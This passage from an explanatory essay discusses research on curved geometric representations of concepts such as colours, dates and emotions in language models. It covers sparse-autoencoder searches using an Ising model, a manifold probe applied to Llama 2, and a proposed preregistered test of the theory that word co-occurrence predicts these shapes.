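Colours are the opposite case, because their representations curve although the words have no obvious symmetry. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents colours on a bowl-like surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. Modell and colleagues found a simpler shape, a rough loop, in a text-embedding model.

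Exact symmetry would require every step around the colour wheel to have the same effect on co-occurrence. This seems unlikely, because some colour names are much more common than others and many have other uses. "Orange" also names a fruit, for example, and red and green often appear together in descriptions of traffic lights.

The theory can predict a shape without exact symmetry, because researchers can compute the eigenvectors numerically, as they did for the US states. A curved colour surface would therefore show that curves don't require symmetry, but they could still come from co-occurrence.

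To test the second claim, someone would have to compute M* for colour names and compare it with a model's Gram matrix. Karkada and colleagues mention colour, temperature and age as further examples of curved representations, but they present the link to word statistics as an assumption. They suggest that if this assumption holds, the theory could show how much a model can learn about perception from text alone.

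With emotions, even the coordinate is uncertain. Psychologists often rate emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are), and some add dominance, the feeling of being in control. A ring in the first two ratings would be weak evidence for a cycle. Words near the middle of both scales rarely count as emotions, so the centre could be empty just because people left such words off the list. As with colours, to make a convincing forecast one would have to fix the words and their ratings first, then predict which emotions have similar vectors.

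Some families of concepts may need a different kind of theory. Karkada and colleagues note that independent yes-or-no attributes, such as gender, produce parallelograms instead of curves, and that the geometry of hierarchies (such as "dog" within "mammal" within "animal") remains unexplained.

### How researchers chose the examples

We can't tell much from the published examples about how common curved representations are. Storan and colleagues state that they chose months, chords and celestial objects because the statistics of these words have the required symmetry, and that many families of words will lack it. Their samples are also small, ranging from the 12 months to 188 celestial objects. Karkada and colleagues examined only the calendar, historical years and US states.

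The survey by Lee and colleagues shows the same imbalance in the wider literature. Its table of evidence on how models represent features has 18 entries. Twelve report linear representations and five report other shapes, including the calendar circles, the number helix and a spiral for the periodic table. Only one reports a failed search, for a representation of relations whose words rarely co-occur, such as a company and its chief executive. The same study did find linear representations in the same two models for relations whose words often co-occur, such as a country and its capital.

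The table is not a random sample of experiments, because it covers only studies that provide evidence for or against linear representations. A researcher who plots ten concepts and finds one attractive ring also has more reason to publish the ring than the other nine plots. To learn how often forecasts fail, we need to know how many concepts researchers tried.

### Searching without a list of concepts

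An automatic search can give a rough idea of how common circular concepts are, because it starts from the model's activations instead of a list of promising concepts. Engels and colleagues searched some 2,500 groups of dictionary entries in two models and found five calendar circles. We cannot treat this ratio as the share of concepts that are circular, because one concept may be split across several groups, and people recognise a ring of months more easily than a ring of unfamiliar features.

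Bhalla and colleagues explain why such splitting happens. A sparse autoencoder could represent a curve with a few shared entries that span all the dimensions it occupies. It could also give each stretch of the curve its own entry, so that one entry responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping entries for each curve. For calendar years, most of their autoencoders had some entries that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years.

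Engels and colleagues had grouped entries that point in similar directions, but entries for distant parts of a curve need not do so. Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by when they are active, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If s_i is 1 when entry i is active and −1 when it is not, the probability of a pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

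where the first sum runs over pairs of entries. The values h_i account for how often each entry is active. J_ij measures the direct link between two entries, after allowing for their links to all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Both signs are informative, since an entry for cold weather and one for extreme heat may belong to the same curve precisely because they are rarely active together.

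The search recovered temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers had already examined using labelled examples. It also found a curve they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

### Guarding against false shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with known answers. They created 48 shapes, six versions each of eight types, and mixed them in a 128-dimensional space. The types included circles, spheres and helices, as well as flat discs and straight line segments, which have no curvature. The method grouped the entries correctly and recovered the form of every type.

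They also compared five ways of measuring the similarity between entries in Llama. The Ising links, and a simpler measure of how often one entry is active when another is, separated the concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The comparison used only nine entries, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, which the researchers had selected with the help of labels. The method can therefore work on real activations, but this test did not measure how often it groups unrelated entries together.

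For several concepts, the researchers also moved activations from one average to another, and the model's answers changed smoothly. Such tests help rule out shapes that exist only in a plot. They are particularly important here because the plotted sentences differed mainly in one property, such as temperature. The principal components of such sentences will almost inevitably reflect that property, so only the shape of the curve and its effect on the answers are informative.

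Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search an unreliable workaround, because entries that respond to several concepts interfere with the grouping. Goodfire, where much of the team works, calls the search a clear success in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* but says it is developing architectures better suited to the task. The paper presents the uncertainty curve as a hypothesis for further experiments, and it is best regarded as one.

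Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, took a different approach. His Manifold Probe needs a labelled concept, so it does not search without a list. But it does not assume that the model stores the concept's value directly. If z is a release date and x is the activation for a song's title, the probe looks for any function f(z) that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can predict. It minimises

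Σ (f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

while keeping f at a fixed variance, so that it cannot simply become zero. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. After finding one function, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. It then estimates the direction in which the model stores each function, and together these directions trace out a curve.

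Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 17,381 places in the United States and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He fitted it to half of each set and tested it on the other half. The most predictable function of time was nearly the date itself. Other functions were also predictable, and combinations of them separated the decades. The features for places separated many of the states.

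The evidence for the curve is that the functions also fit new titles, which would not happen if they had captured only noise. The curve's smoothness is not evidence, because the method builds it in. The probe could still be confusing date with other properties. Its theory assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else about the work, but title styles change over time, and the mix of songs, films and books may also vary by decade.

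Modell therefore tested whether the model uses the curve. He took 1,400 works from the test set, added the curve's vector for a chosen year to the activation at the end of each title, and recorded the probability that the model gave a release date within two years of the target. The intervention worked best around layers 8 and 14, and its effect disappeared by layer 20. This supports the claim that the model uses the dates represented by the curve, although success varied considerably with the target year.

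Modell estimates that the probe may also need tens of thousands of examples for a state-of-the-art model, unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions. Seven weekday names would be too few, but thousands of sentences about weekdays might be enough.

### A forecast fixed before looking

Storan and colleagues derived the best-known shapes (the month circle, the circle of fifths and the celestial sphere) after other researchers had reported them. Their prediction for the chords also leaves out some simpler patterns that the theorem allows, because those patterns are weak in the actual embeddings. For the stars, they chose which components to search for the second-degree harmonics after plotting the activations. Shuffling the objects' positions guards against a chance match, but it does not make these choices independent of the result.

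The curves for years, the predictions for held-out chorales and the higher harmonics in the star data come closer to true forecasts. But none of these tests started with a broad set of concepts whose shapes were unknown.

Such a test would need an open model with published training text, such as OLMo. The researchers would select perhaps forty families of words by a fixed rule, for example every list of suitable length in a reference work. The selection should include cyclic families like the zodiac, ordered ones like military ranks and unordered ones like blood types. Before running the model, they would publish each family's coordinate, predicted Gram matrix and leading shape, and list the families for which they predict no stable shape from the counts. They would also fix the prompts, the layer and the measure of success. About two of forty separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would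 succeed by chance even if the theory had no predictive value, so the researchers would have to report all forty results and correct for multiple testing.

The theory should also have to predict better than the simple rule that cyclic concepts form circles, ordered ones form open curves and unordered ones form neither. The theory and the rule make the same prediction for months and weekdays, so more examples of that kind would add little. Families of concepts where the two disagree would be more informative. If there were twenty such families and each outcome were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the theory would get sixteen or more right by luck only about 0.6% of the time.

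Lee and colleagues regard the steady replacement of language models as an obstacle, because a result for one model may not hold for the next, but it also lets researchers test their forecasts on new models. If they publish the forecasts before a model finishes training, nobody can have adjusted them to its activations. They could also train a second copy on text with some of the compass words swapped, which would change the order predicted from the counts. If the order in the model changed accordingly, this would be much stronger evidence than finding another circle of months.
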